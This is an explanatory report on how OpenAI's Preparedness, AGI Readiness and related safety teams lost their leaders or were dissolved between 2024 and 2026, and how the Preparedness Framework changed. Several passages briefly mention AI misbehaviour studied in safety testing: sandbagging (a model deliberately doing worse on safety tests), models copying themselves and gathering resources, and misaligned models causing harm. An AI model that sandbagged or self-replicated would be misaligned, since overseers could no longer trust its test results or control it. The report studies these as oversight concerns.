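# Leadership turnover in OpenAI's Preparedness and AGI Readiness teams, 2024–2025

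## The two teams and what they were set up to do

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested new models for catastrophic risks. The team lost two heads between July 2024 and April 2025, and OpenAI was advertising for a new head in December 2025. The company's AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world could handle far more capable AI. OpenAI closed that team in October 2024.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, the company defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or severely harm many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This includes risks well short of human extinction, such as a model helping a small group release a pathogen or letting criminals knock out a country's power grid.

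### The Preparedness team

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 and put the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry in charge. It started from questions it could not yet answer: how dangerous frontier models, the most capable yet built, are when people misuse them; what a sound system for monitoring and containing their dangerous capabilities would look like; and what someone could do with a model's stolen weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

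The team's first job was capability testing, which means finding the most harmful things a model can do when a skilled person tries to elicit them. In internal red teaming, which is similar, staff act as attackers and look for ways to use the model for harm. OpenAI had done some of this before, mostly with outsiders. In an update for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described how testers had put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved the testers several hours of research with no loss of accuracy, but the company judged that access to the model was not enough by itself to let anyone build a weapon. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources on their own, and found them ineffective at it.

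Those tests were concentrated around the release of one model. Preparedness was meant to test continuously and add forecasting, so that the company would have some months' warning of a dangerous capability. The warning matters because securing a company's computers against a determined thief takes a long time, and there is little point in starting once the model worth stealing exists.

The team's remaining job was to develop and maintain what OpenAI then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. The policy was to cover how to run the tests, which protective steps should follow from which results, and who would be responsible for the decisions. It became the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic and others called similar documents "responsible scaling policies." OpenAI avoided that term, reasoning that better algorithms can suddenly make a model much more capable without a large increase in scale.

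The company also ran a public contest to find dangers it had not thought of, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. The contest drew hundreds of entries, and the winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and interfering with the doses of medical patients. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could help malicious people persuade others, through radicalisation or political influence campaigns. OpenAI later removed persuasion from the team's original list of four risks, which also included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that replicate themselves.

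OpenAI launched the team before it published the framework on 18 December 2023. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum on 6 December that the company had already launched the team and was still developing the framework. Some accounts date the team to December, including the summary of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, which describes the framework as forming the team. Mądry listed much the same duties as the October announcement, and added a standing search for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet thought to track. He also wanted the field to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and data-driven predictions.

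Madry (2023) made the same pitch more loosely in a talk that month, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. "In academia, you start a committee; in industry, you start a team," he said. He wanted his staff to be able to show that a risk was real or, more importantly, that it was not real yet, and he warned that the second claim needed very good grounds. He acknowledged that the field had little science to draw on. He also wanted the team to work out procedures and partnerships so that someone would act on its measurements.

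### The framework, 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divides catastrophic risk into four categories. They are cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, usually shortened to CBRN; persuasion; and model autonomy, which takes in a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and do AI research unaided. Each category has four levels, from Low to Critical. The CBRN scale shows how they work:

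- **Low:** the model is about as much use as a textbook or a search engine.
- **Medium:** it gives meaningful help to people who are already experts.
- **High:** someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could use it to create a threat, or an expert could use it to develop a new one.
- **Critical:** anyone at all could use it to create a known threat, or an expert could use it to develop a new one comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents, or the model could carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

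The scale mostly measures who could do harm with the model's help and how much skill they would still need. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them.

Preparedness had to score a model twice in each category, before and after safeguards, which OpenAI called "mitigations". For the first score, the testers used the worst case they could construct, including versions of the model that they had trained specifically for the misuse in question and left without safeguards. For the second, they tested the model with its safeguards on and tried to get around them. In OpenAI's hypothetical example scorecard, a model rates Medium for persuasion before safeguards, because its political articles persuade readers about as well as a typical op-ed, and Low after them.

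The score without safeguards determined how tightly OpenAI should guard the model, since a thief who strips out the protections gets the raw capability. OpenAI could release the model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that score was High or below. OpenAI was to run the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts gains from better algorithms, had more than doubled.

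The Preparedness team designed and ran the tests, kept the scorecard up to date, watched for new kinds of risk, forecast changes in the known ones and wrote a monthly report for the company's leadership and board. It also ran safety drills to rehearse for a fast-moving emergency and coordinated outside audits. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the test results and recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. Madry expected its members to come from product and research as well as from the safety teams. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the resulting decisions.

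The company replaced this version on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", by which it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. "Many individuals" had become thousands. The four categories gave way to two lists. Tracked Categories are the areas in which OpenAI tests every major release and prepares safeguards in advance, and there are three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To get on this list a risk has to meet five criteria:

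- There must be a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Testers must be able to measure the capability.
- The harm must be severe in the sense just given.
- It must be "net new", something people could not bring about with the tools of about 2021.
- It must be instantaneous or irremediable, so that nobody could repair the damage after the fact.

Research Categories are areas that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet those criteria. OpenAI promised to keep studying these dangers and to develop better tests for them. It moved most of the old autonomy category to this list. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats there, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and an AI company cannot fully study it. One new entry was sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. If a model can do this, all its other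 test results are less trustworthy.

OpenAI put persuasion on neither list. In its summary of the changes, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules on how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The risk that most of the contest entrants had worried about thus moved from testing before release to a system that relies largely on product rules and on catching abuse afterwards. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

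Only two levels remained, and they now measured capability rather than risk. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model has Critical capability if it opens a new route with no ready precedent, and it then also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In biology, a model now reaches High if it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what that person could do with the tools of 2021.

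OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in the day-to-day work. Medium had in fact been the highest score at which a model could be released, but the boundary that triggered action was the one between Medium and High, and the 2025 rules kept it. The larger change was the removal of the second score, given after safeguards were taken into account. Under the 2023 rules, safeguards could lower a model's score from High to Medium. The 2025 rules leave the model at High and have SAG judge from a separate report whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This prevents a dangerous model with good protections from being confused with a harmless one, but it also relies more on judgement, because no second score has to fall below a stated line.

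OpenAI first placed a model at the upper level on 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The 2025 text was by then due for revision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it had decided that it needed something broader, with more attention to what models might do while still in training (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

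### The AGI Readiness team

AGI Readiness grew out of an older group called Policy Research, and Miles Brundage led both. The name probably changed in 2024, since the December 2023 framework still lists Policy Research among the teams that Preparedness should consult. Most of what is known about the team's responsibilities comes from *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, the post in which Brundage announced his departure in October 2024 after more than six years at the company.

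Brundage credited the two teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme and driving its first several system cards, the company's reports on the safety testing of new models. The teams also published research on frontier AI regulation, AI agents and compute governance, which is the use of control over computer chips to pursue policy goals. Preparedness later inherited some of the testing practices that this policy group had helped build.

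In his last role, as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, Brundage came to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to look after increasingly powerful capabilities from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI and its competitors. He used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely. He did not think of AGI as a line crossed on a particular day, and his team had been working on a scheme of levels to replace the yes-or-no question.

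The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI's executives and board. Fortune (2024) described its task as thinking about policies to help both the company and society at large prepare for AGI, and NBC DFW gave a similar account. Until shortly before the team's end, it included an economic research sub-team under Pamela Mishkin. This research fit the goal of preparing society, which would be unready if AI put people out of work faster than society could adjust, even if no model ever helped anyone build a weapon.

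The team's role was advisory, unlike that of Preparedness. The 2023 framework made Preparedness responsible for producing scores and forecasts on a schedule, along with a monthly report. It mentions Policy Research only as a group that could suggest safeguards and comment on the scorecard. Advisers can have a lot of influence if executives listen to them. But if an advisory team is disbanded, no scheduled test or report stops, so an outsider would have trouble telling what had changed.

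### Four kinds of safety work

News coverage tends to label all of these groups "safety", which makes the departures hard to interpret. Suppose a new model can coach a beginner through making a known pathogen. A tester tries to discover this before release and to measure how much the model adds to what the beginner could have found without it. An alignment researcher tries to ensure that the model does what people intend, even when it is more capable than the people checking it. After release, the staff who police misuse look for customers asking about pathogens and shut down their accounts. A policy adviser considers whether the company should release such a model yet, what it should tell governments, and what the law should require of every developer.

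Several teams at OpenAI worked on safety in late 2023, and Madry placed three of them along a spectrum. Safety Systems, at one end, worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, and Superalignment, at the other, worried about bad AIs doing bad things to people. Preparedness was in between, concerned with "bad people doing bad things with AI" and how that danger would change over time.

The scheme is useful but a little too neat. Safety Systems and Preparedness differ mainly in time and scale, with Safety Systems covering everyday abuse of present products and Preparedness covering mass harm from future models. Preparedness also covered dangers that don't depend on human malice, since its list included self-replicating models from the start. The 2025 framework goes further and calls for separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models that cause harm by their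 own actions.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led Superalignment, the most ambitious of these teams. In its update for the UK summit, OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem of aligning systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. The team lasted about a year. In May 2024, Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into the company's wider research.

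The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether Preparedness still exists as a team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026 and handed its subjects to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts otherwise describe much the same arrangement.

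TNW counted Preparedness as the third safety team that OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Leaving aside OpenAI's denial, that count is fair, but the three teams did different work, so losing each one would leave a different gap.

| Team | Task | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Test frontier models for catastrophic risks, forecast those risks, maintain the framework | Announced October 2023; reportedly disbanded July 2026, which OpenAI denies |
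| AGI Readiness | Advise executives and the board on the company's and the world's readiness for more capable AI | Grew out of Policy Research; closed October 2024 |
| Superalignment | Find ways to align AI systems much smarter than people | Announced 2023; dissolved May 2024 |
| Safety Systems | Make current models safe to release and guard against their misuse | In place by October 2023; safety work moved back into research in July 2026, according to TNW |
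| Mission Alignment | Take on some of AGI Readiness's projects, under Josh Achiam | Still forming in October 2024 |

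## The Preparedness team changes heads, July 2024 to April 2025

Madry ran the Preparedness team for about nine months, until mid-July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to a research job on reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, then gave up the post after about eight months to become an intern on another team. The public learned of the first change from a news report and of the second from LinkedIn. Most of the detail therefore comes from short company statements and reporters' anonymous sources.

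### Madry's reassignment

Stephanie Palazzolo first reported Madry's removal on 23 July 2024, in The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI had told its staff the week before that Madry would take on a "bigger role within the research organization" and do fundamental work on reasoning (getting models to work through a hard problem in steps before they answer). An unnamed person who had seen the announcement thought the new role looked much less prominent than the old one.

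CNBC confirmed the move through its own unnamed sources, in a story that NBC Connecticut also ran as *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. CNBC dated the decision to less than a week before 22 July, so OpenAI probably reassigned Madry between 16 and 21 July.

Reuters published two versions of the story. Kaur's *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* relayed only The Information's account, because neither OpenAI nor Madry had replied. By the second version, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted about the move on X, and Kaur and Biswas quoted him as writing that Madry was working on a "new and v(very) important research project". Altman added that Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". A company spokesperson repeated the phrase about a bigger role.

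The spokesperson also told Reuters that Preparedness helped evaluate the "artificial general intelligence readiness" of OpenAI's models. Preparedness was separate from Brundage's AGI Readiness team, despite the similar wording.

The Information reported that Madry had been removed as head of Preparedness, while OpenAI said he was taking on a bigger role. Both descriptions could be true. Reasoning was about to become central to OpenAI's research, and the company released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. But Madry gave up his team and his duties under the 2023 framework, including the monthly report to OpenAI's leadership and board, so the move took a senior person off catastrophic risk even if it was a promotion.

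A former senior employee, quoted anonymously in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, found this particularly alarming and said that Madry had at one point been the only one in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". That is hard to check and probably too strong. The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI created in May 2024 included Madry, Weng and John Schulman, the co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work. But a seat does not guarantee influence, and both leaders of Superalignment had resigned that same month. Madry was at least one of the few senior people still in a safety-focused role.

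Press coverage gave some readers the impression that Madry would return. Robson (2024), in *OpenAI safety leader switches duties to work on “very important research project”*, wrote that he was leaving Preparedness "temporarily", and Reuters reported that his successors would take over "in the meanwhile". The lines that both outlets quoted from Altman's post include no promise that Madry would return, and he did not go back to the role.

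### The senators' letter

On 22 July, the day before the story broke, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner are Democrats, and Angus King of Maine is an independent, as NM Political Report noted. CNBC called the five a group of Democrats.

The senators made twelve requests and wanted answers by 13 August, about three weeks later. Their main questions were these:

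- **Computing power:** Would OpenAI honour its promise to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and if not, what share was it giving? (The senators put this more broadly than OpenAI had, since the pledge covered only the computing power that the company had already secured when it made it.)
- **Staff who speak up:** Would OpenAI stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements, and drop other contract terms that could punish critics, such as those blocking them from selling their shares? Did it follow the non-retaliation rules that it imposed on its own suppliers?
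- **Theft:** How did OpenAI protect its models and research from criminals and foreign adversaries?
- **Testing:** Did independent experts test its systems before release, and would it let US government agencies test its next foundation model?
- **Misuse after release:** What problems had OpenAI seen with its latest models, and how large would a risk have to grow before its monitoring was highly likely to catch it?

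They also asked for documents showing how OpenAI planned to meet the voluntary safety commitments it had made to the White House in 2023.

The questions about theft and testing concerned Preparedness's work, but the senators mentioned neither the team nor Madry. They relied on press reports from May to mid-July about resignations at Superalignment, whistleblowers, a hack of OpenAI, and the testing of its models. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) connected the letter mainly with employees' warnings that the company had rushed safety tests of its latest model. The Washington Post had reported those warnings earlier that month.

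Neither the letter nor Madry's reassignment appears to have caused the other, though the two became news within a day of each other. OpenAI moved Madry first, so the letter could have caused the move only if the company knew it was coming, and there is no evidence that it did. Every report that the senators cited for their concerns predates the move, which was not yet public when they wrote.

The Washington Post's article on rushed testing is a more plausible cause of the reassignment. It appeared on 12 July, a few days before Madry was moved, and he was responsible for testing before release. Still, the timing is the only evidence of a link, and OpenAI was facing so much criticism that summer that the reassignment of almost any safety executive could have come within a week of a critical article.

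OpenAI published several statements on X after the letter, "possibly in response", according to The Decoder. The company pointed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Preparedness Framework and its revision of the employment contracts as reassurance. At about the same time, it replaced the person in charge of maintaining the framework.

### The successors

Altman named Weng and Candela to take over from Madry but did not explain how they would divide the job. Weng led Safety Systems, so giving her a role in Preparedness brought work on everyday and catastrophic misuse closer together, which is presumably what Altman meant by unifying the work. Candela later called himself the "Former Head of Preparedness" on LinkedIn, and Obsolete treats him as Madry's successor without mentioning Weng's role. Most likely Candela had the title and ran the team, while Weng oversaw it as part of a larger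 organisation.

The Information reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, did much of the managing. Kaur attributed this to a single unnamed "person familiar with the matter". The parts of Altman's post that Reuters quoted mention only Candela and Weng. The two accounts are compatible, because an executive can be responsible for a team while a researcher plans its tests and assigns the work.

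If Patwardhan ran the daily work, the tests could have continued with little interruption when the people above her later left. But the team would have lost someone senior enough to argue with other executives about the results.

Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, four months after Altman named her. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems. Candela, the other successor Altman had named, was still at OpenAI.

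The Safety and Security Committee also lost staff members to the departures. Obsolete lists five from May 2024: Madry, Weng, Schulman, head of security Matt Knight, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, then joined Murati's company in February 2025. By April 2025, Madry, Weng, and Schulman, the three whose main work had been safety, had left OpenAI or changed jobs, while Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs there.

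### Madry's later work

OpenAI told CNBC in July 2024 that Madry would still do core AI safety work in his new role. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) similarly described the job as related to AI reasoning, with safety "a related part". Neither description gives an example of his safety work, so it is unclear how much of his time he spent on it, if any.

Madry's commercial work is easier to identify. In 2025, OpenAI began selling custom AI services to large customers for at least $10 million each. Its "forward-deployed engineers" work inside a client's organisation, adapt models such as GPT-4o to the client's data, and build tools around them. LatestLY reported that this team was under Madry. Shapiro (2025), in *OpenAI Launches $10M+ Custom AI Consulting for Enterprises and Government*, wrote that Madry led the programme "in part", and named the US Department of Defense and the Southeast Asian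 technology company Grab as early clients.

Both articles draw on the same report by The Information, so they do not confirm each other, and Shapiro wrote hers with help from ChatGPT. She described Madry as a researcher who aligned language models with clients' objectives. "Aligned" here means tailored to what a customer wants, which is different from alignment in the safety sense, so her article is poor evidence that Madry was still working on safety. If The Information's report was right, Madry was helping to run a consulting business within about a year and a half of leaving his post as OpenAI's first head of catastrophic-risk testing.

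Madry has since left the company. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which credits The Verge, reported that he planned a new venture on the economic implications of AI.

### Candela becomes an intern

On 14 April 2025, Candela announced on LinkedIn that he was an intern. Three weeks earlier, he had joined an OpenAI team that works on uses of AI in healthcare. He wrote that he had been a manager since 2009, had not contributed any code for 11 years, and had drifted away from hands-on work.

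That dates the change to about 24 March. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Leadership updates* (2025) that three leaders, including Mark Chen, were taking on additional responsibilities. Candela was not among them. The public learned that he no longer led Preparedness only when he mentioned his new job, and Obsolete reported the change the next day.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". For now he was focusing on other areas that excited him. The assurance is weak, since its wording would fit anything from a regular advisory role to an occasional conversation.

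OpenAI published the new framework on 15 April, shortly after Obsolete had contacted the company for comment. Candela, who had helped prepare it, had moved about three weeks earlier. The end of a large project is a natural time to change jobs, but an experienced head would be particularly useful then, because the team has to turn new rules into tests and deadlines.

Unlike Madry, Candela explained the change publicly himself, saying he had chosen it because he missed building things. People do put the best face on a job change on LinkedIn, but no anonymous colleague has given a different account, and a manager whom OpenAI was pushing out would be unlikely to end up as an intern on a team he liked. The simplest reading is that he wanted to go. That is mildly reassuring about his reasons, but it does not explain why OpenAI did not publicly name a new head.

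### The reorganisation of early 2025

OpenAI may have already changed the job. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation and put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. The role rotates, with one-year terms.

OpenAI's 2023 framework already provided for a group like SAG, although Obsolete describes the April 2025 version as introducing it. The concentration of governance in SAG was new. The spokesperson said Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judging which safeguards a model needed, although formally SAG makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

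The spokesperson said the group had been working under Agarwal for two months, which would put the start of her term in mid-February, more than a month before Candela moved. The head of Preparedness may therefore no longer have had much say over governance by the time Candela left.

OpenAI divided the remaining preparedness work among several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Under the 2023 plan, for example, Preparedness would design the test for whether a model could coach a beginner through making a pathogen, score the model with and without its safeguards, and send the results to SAG. After the reorganisation, one team could run the test while another built the safeguards, and SAG would judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

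There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way, since specialists in each team can work more closely with the people who build the models. But no single team is responsible for following a risk from the first forecast to the final safeguard. If the biology test is late or the safeguards team never sees the results, SAG has to notice. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on SAG, and OpenAI did not list the group's members in the new framework.

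The one-year term is a further complication. The spokesperson said rotation would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". A new chair may well notice things that the previous one had stopped seeing. But a chair needs time to learn which test results to distrust and which executives to press, and will have to hand over the job soon after learning this.

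Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" even for people inside the company, who could not easily tell what OpenAI had promised or whether anyone was doing it. This person was describing conditions before leaving, at a date that is unclear, so the remark cannot show that the reorganisation made things worse. It suggests that OpenAI already had trouble keeping track of who was responsible for what, and spreading the work more widely could easily worsen that problem.

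This did not mean that OpenAI had formally disbanded Preparedness. The spokesperson referred to distributing the team's work, and in December 2025 the company advertised for a new head.

### What remains unknown

The largest gap is why Madry was reassigned. In July 2024 Altman gave two explanations, an important research project and the unification of safety work. OpenAI may have needed Madry elsewhere and then had to find someone to take over his team, or it may have wanted to reorganise safety and then had to find him something else to do. The Information's headline called him a "onetime ally" of Altman, which could suggest a falling-out, but Altman's public description of the new work gives no sign of one.

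It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI's leadership told the staff and Altman told the public, but that does not establish who wanted the move. Madry may have asked for the research job, accepted it reluctantly, or had no choice. Either "removed" or "bigger role" could be misleading, depending on whether he wanted the job. He did not respond to Reuters at the time.

Several smaller questions are also open:

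- How did Candela and Weng divide the job, and who took over Weng's share when she left in November 2024?
- How long did Patwardhan manage the daily work, assuming the anonymous source was right about it?
- Which of the old head's duties still existed when Candela left, and who took on each of them?
- Who chose Agarwal to chair SAG, and who else sat on it?

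## The closing of the AGI Readiness team in October 2024

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced on Wednesday 23 October 2024 that he was resigning, that Friday would be his last day, and that OpenAI was splitting up the team. He gave three reasons for resigning but did not explain why the team was closing. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* includes a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry but did not mention the team.

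### Which decision came first

Neither Brundage nor OpenAI said whether he decided to leave before or after the decision to close the team, or who made the decision to close it. The best clues are in Brundage's farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* printed in full. He wrote that he had "recently" decided to leave and that OpenAI would reassign most of the team. He also wrote that Economic Research had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently", so OpenAI had apparently begun to break up the team before the closure became public.

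Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested that losing the economists to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, may have been "a final straw" for Brundage. By Meyer's account, Brundage had already lost some near-term policy research to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, two executives with political backgrounds. Silicon Valley calls this "getting layered", and it often happens at fast-growing technology companies when senior hires take over parts of an early employee's job. Meyer's explanation is reasonable, but Brundage did not respond to questions. Given the dates, he could just as well have told his managers that he was leaving before they found the economists a new boss.

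OpenAI's executives had some notice of Brundage's departure. He thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for comments on drafts of his post, and the company had already offered him funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones. It divided the AGI Readiness team instead of looking for a new head.

Most likely, Brundage resigned from a team that had already shrunk, and OpenAI then decided to disband the rest. He called his position "essentially my dream job", which would be an odd description if the company had already abolished it. But this is an inference from a few phrases in a polite farewell.

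### Brundage's three reasons

Brundage found it hard to rank his reasons for leaving. His job left him no time for several research topics he thought important, and he believed he could do more good on some of them from outside the industry. He also struggled to publish on everything he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and people reviewed its output from so many angles. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

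Reporters used stronger terms than Brundage did in his post. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say in published research, and Obsolete concluded that the company was policing his publications too harshly. The post does not make clear whether the rules had tightened or existing rules had begun to affect more of his work.

In the post, Brundage argued that a race between democracies and autocracies would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make an attack on Taiwan more likely. That opinion would have been awkward to publish from inside OpenAI, since Altman, according to Obsolete, was among those pushing for such a race.

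Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation whose people he worked with every day, and he thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Working in industry was a particular handicap when he argued that AI was improving very quickly and that governments needed to act sooner, because people often dismissed such claims from industry as hype.

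Brundage's remaining reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told executives and the board what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside. An X user quoted by Obsolete was suspicious of this, reasoning that Brundage would surely have new things to say on the subject, so he must have seen that the executives weren't listening. That may be right, but the post does not show it. He could also have left because the remaining work was for the executives to do.

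Obsolete suspected the timing was related to reports that OpenAI was trying to restructure as a for-profit company. Brundage had been concerned when OpenAI first created a for-profit arm in 2019, but had taken comfort from how many colleagues raised the same concern. Many of his old collaborators had since left. Obsolete checked four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who had been at OpenAI were still there.

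Obsolete also suggested that Brundage might keep any grievances to himself because, if he thought OpenAI could still improve, public criticism might scare off the safety-minded people it most needed. This theory is almost impossible to test, since an unhappy employee with that motive would write the same friendly farewell as a contented one. Brundage did encourage people to work at OpenAI, especially on safety and security.

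### Not ready, but perhaps on track

Brundage also said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a different question.

A company that is not ready for AGI today may still be on track to be ready when it arrives, but this is hard to judge because nobody knows when that will be. Brundage thought whether OpenAI was on track depended on how its safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how difficult safety turned out to be, among other things. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction, but he did not say the company was on track. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him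 working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

The coverage left out much of this. NBC DFW quoted the statement that nobody was ready but omitted the qualification. Meyer kept the remark about OpenAI's leaders but not the distinction between being ready and being on track. The subheading in Obsolete gave only the view that the world was not ready for powerful AI, although the article quoted the whole passage and called the clarification "less than reassuring". Techyes (2024) also kept the qualification in the body of its story.

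Brundage was making a claim about every frontier AI company, and he believed that his own employers agreed with it. Without that context, he sounds like a whistleblower reporting on OpenAI specifically.

Some of the coverage also misdescribed the team's job. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* said the team developed safeguards, while Quartz correctly described it as advisory. The Decoder article also said Brundage had serious concerns about the team's closure, but his post contains no complaint about it.

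### Where the staff and projects went

Pamela Mishkin's Economic Research group, part of AGI Readiness, moved under Chatterji, who had advised the Obama and Biden White Houses and had been chief economist at the US Department of Commerce. Brundage did not say which teams the other staff would join. He was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was still building.

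Steven Adler, a former member, described the team's work in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The interviewer had confused AGI Readiness with Preparedness, and Adler clarified that he had worked on the Preparedness Framework from a separate governance team. That team became AGI Readiness after policymakers began paying attention to its earlier subjects and it turned to longer-term questions, such as how to spread AGI's benefits to everyone and avoid destabilising shocks.

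Adler's main project there was "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Many passports, for example, contain a chip with the government's digital signature. Using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a holder could show that they have a valid US passport without showing which one. Adler thought the need for such credentials was becoming urgent because AI agents could do more and more of what people do on computers, and could already solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

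Rosie Campbell left OpenAI late in 2024 after almost three and a half years. She had worked on dangerous-capability tests with Adler, on governing AI agents, and on whether AI systems might be sentient. In her farewell message, she told colleagues that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could not see a place for herself to continue this kind of work at the company. She was grateful that OpenAI had supported such neglected and slightly odd research, but some of the past year's changes had unsettled her.

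Campbell's account is the best evidence of what distributing the team meant in practice. OpenAI could give every researcher a new position even if no other team took up their research. However, she was speaking for herself, and other members may have continued their projects.

Adler also left late in 2024, after four years, and announced his departure the following January. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quoted him as calling an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". Adler feared that even a company that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would speed up because its rivals might cut corners. The remarks Nolan quoted are about the whole industry, so they are weak evidence that Adler left because his team closed.

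### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

On 25 September 2024, four weeks before Brundage's resignation became public, Altman announced that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted a company description of the team's job, which was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That sounds much more like technical alignment research. Platformer's version fits better with the team's size of seven employees and with Achiam's next job.

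OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment early in 2026, after about sixteen months, and transferred its staff to other teams. According to Data Phoenix, the company attributed this to routine reorganisation, and a spokesperson said the members were doing similar work in their new roles but did not say what those roles were. Any projects Achiam had inherited from AGI Readiness had now lost their team twice, and it is unclear how many were still running.

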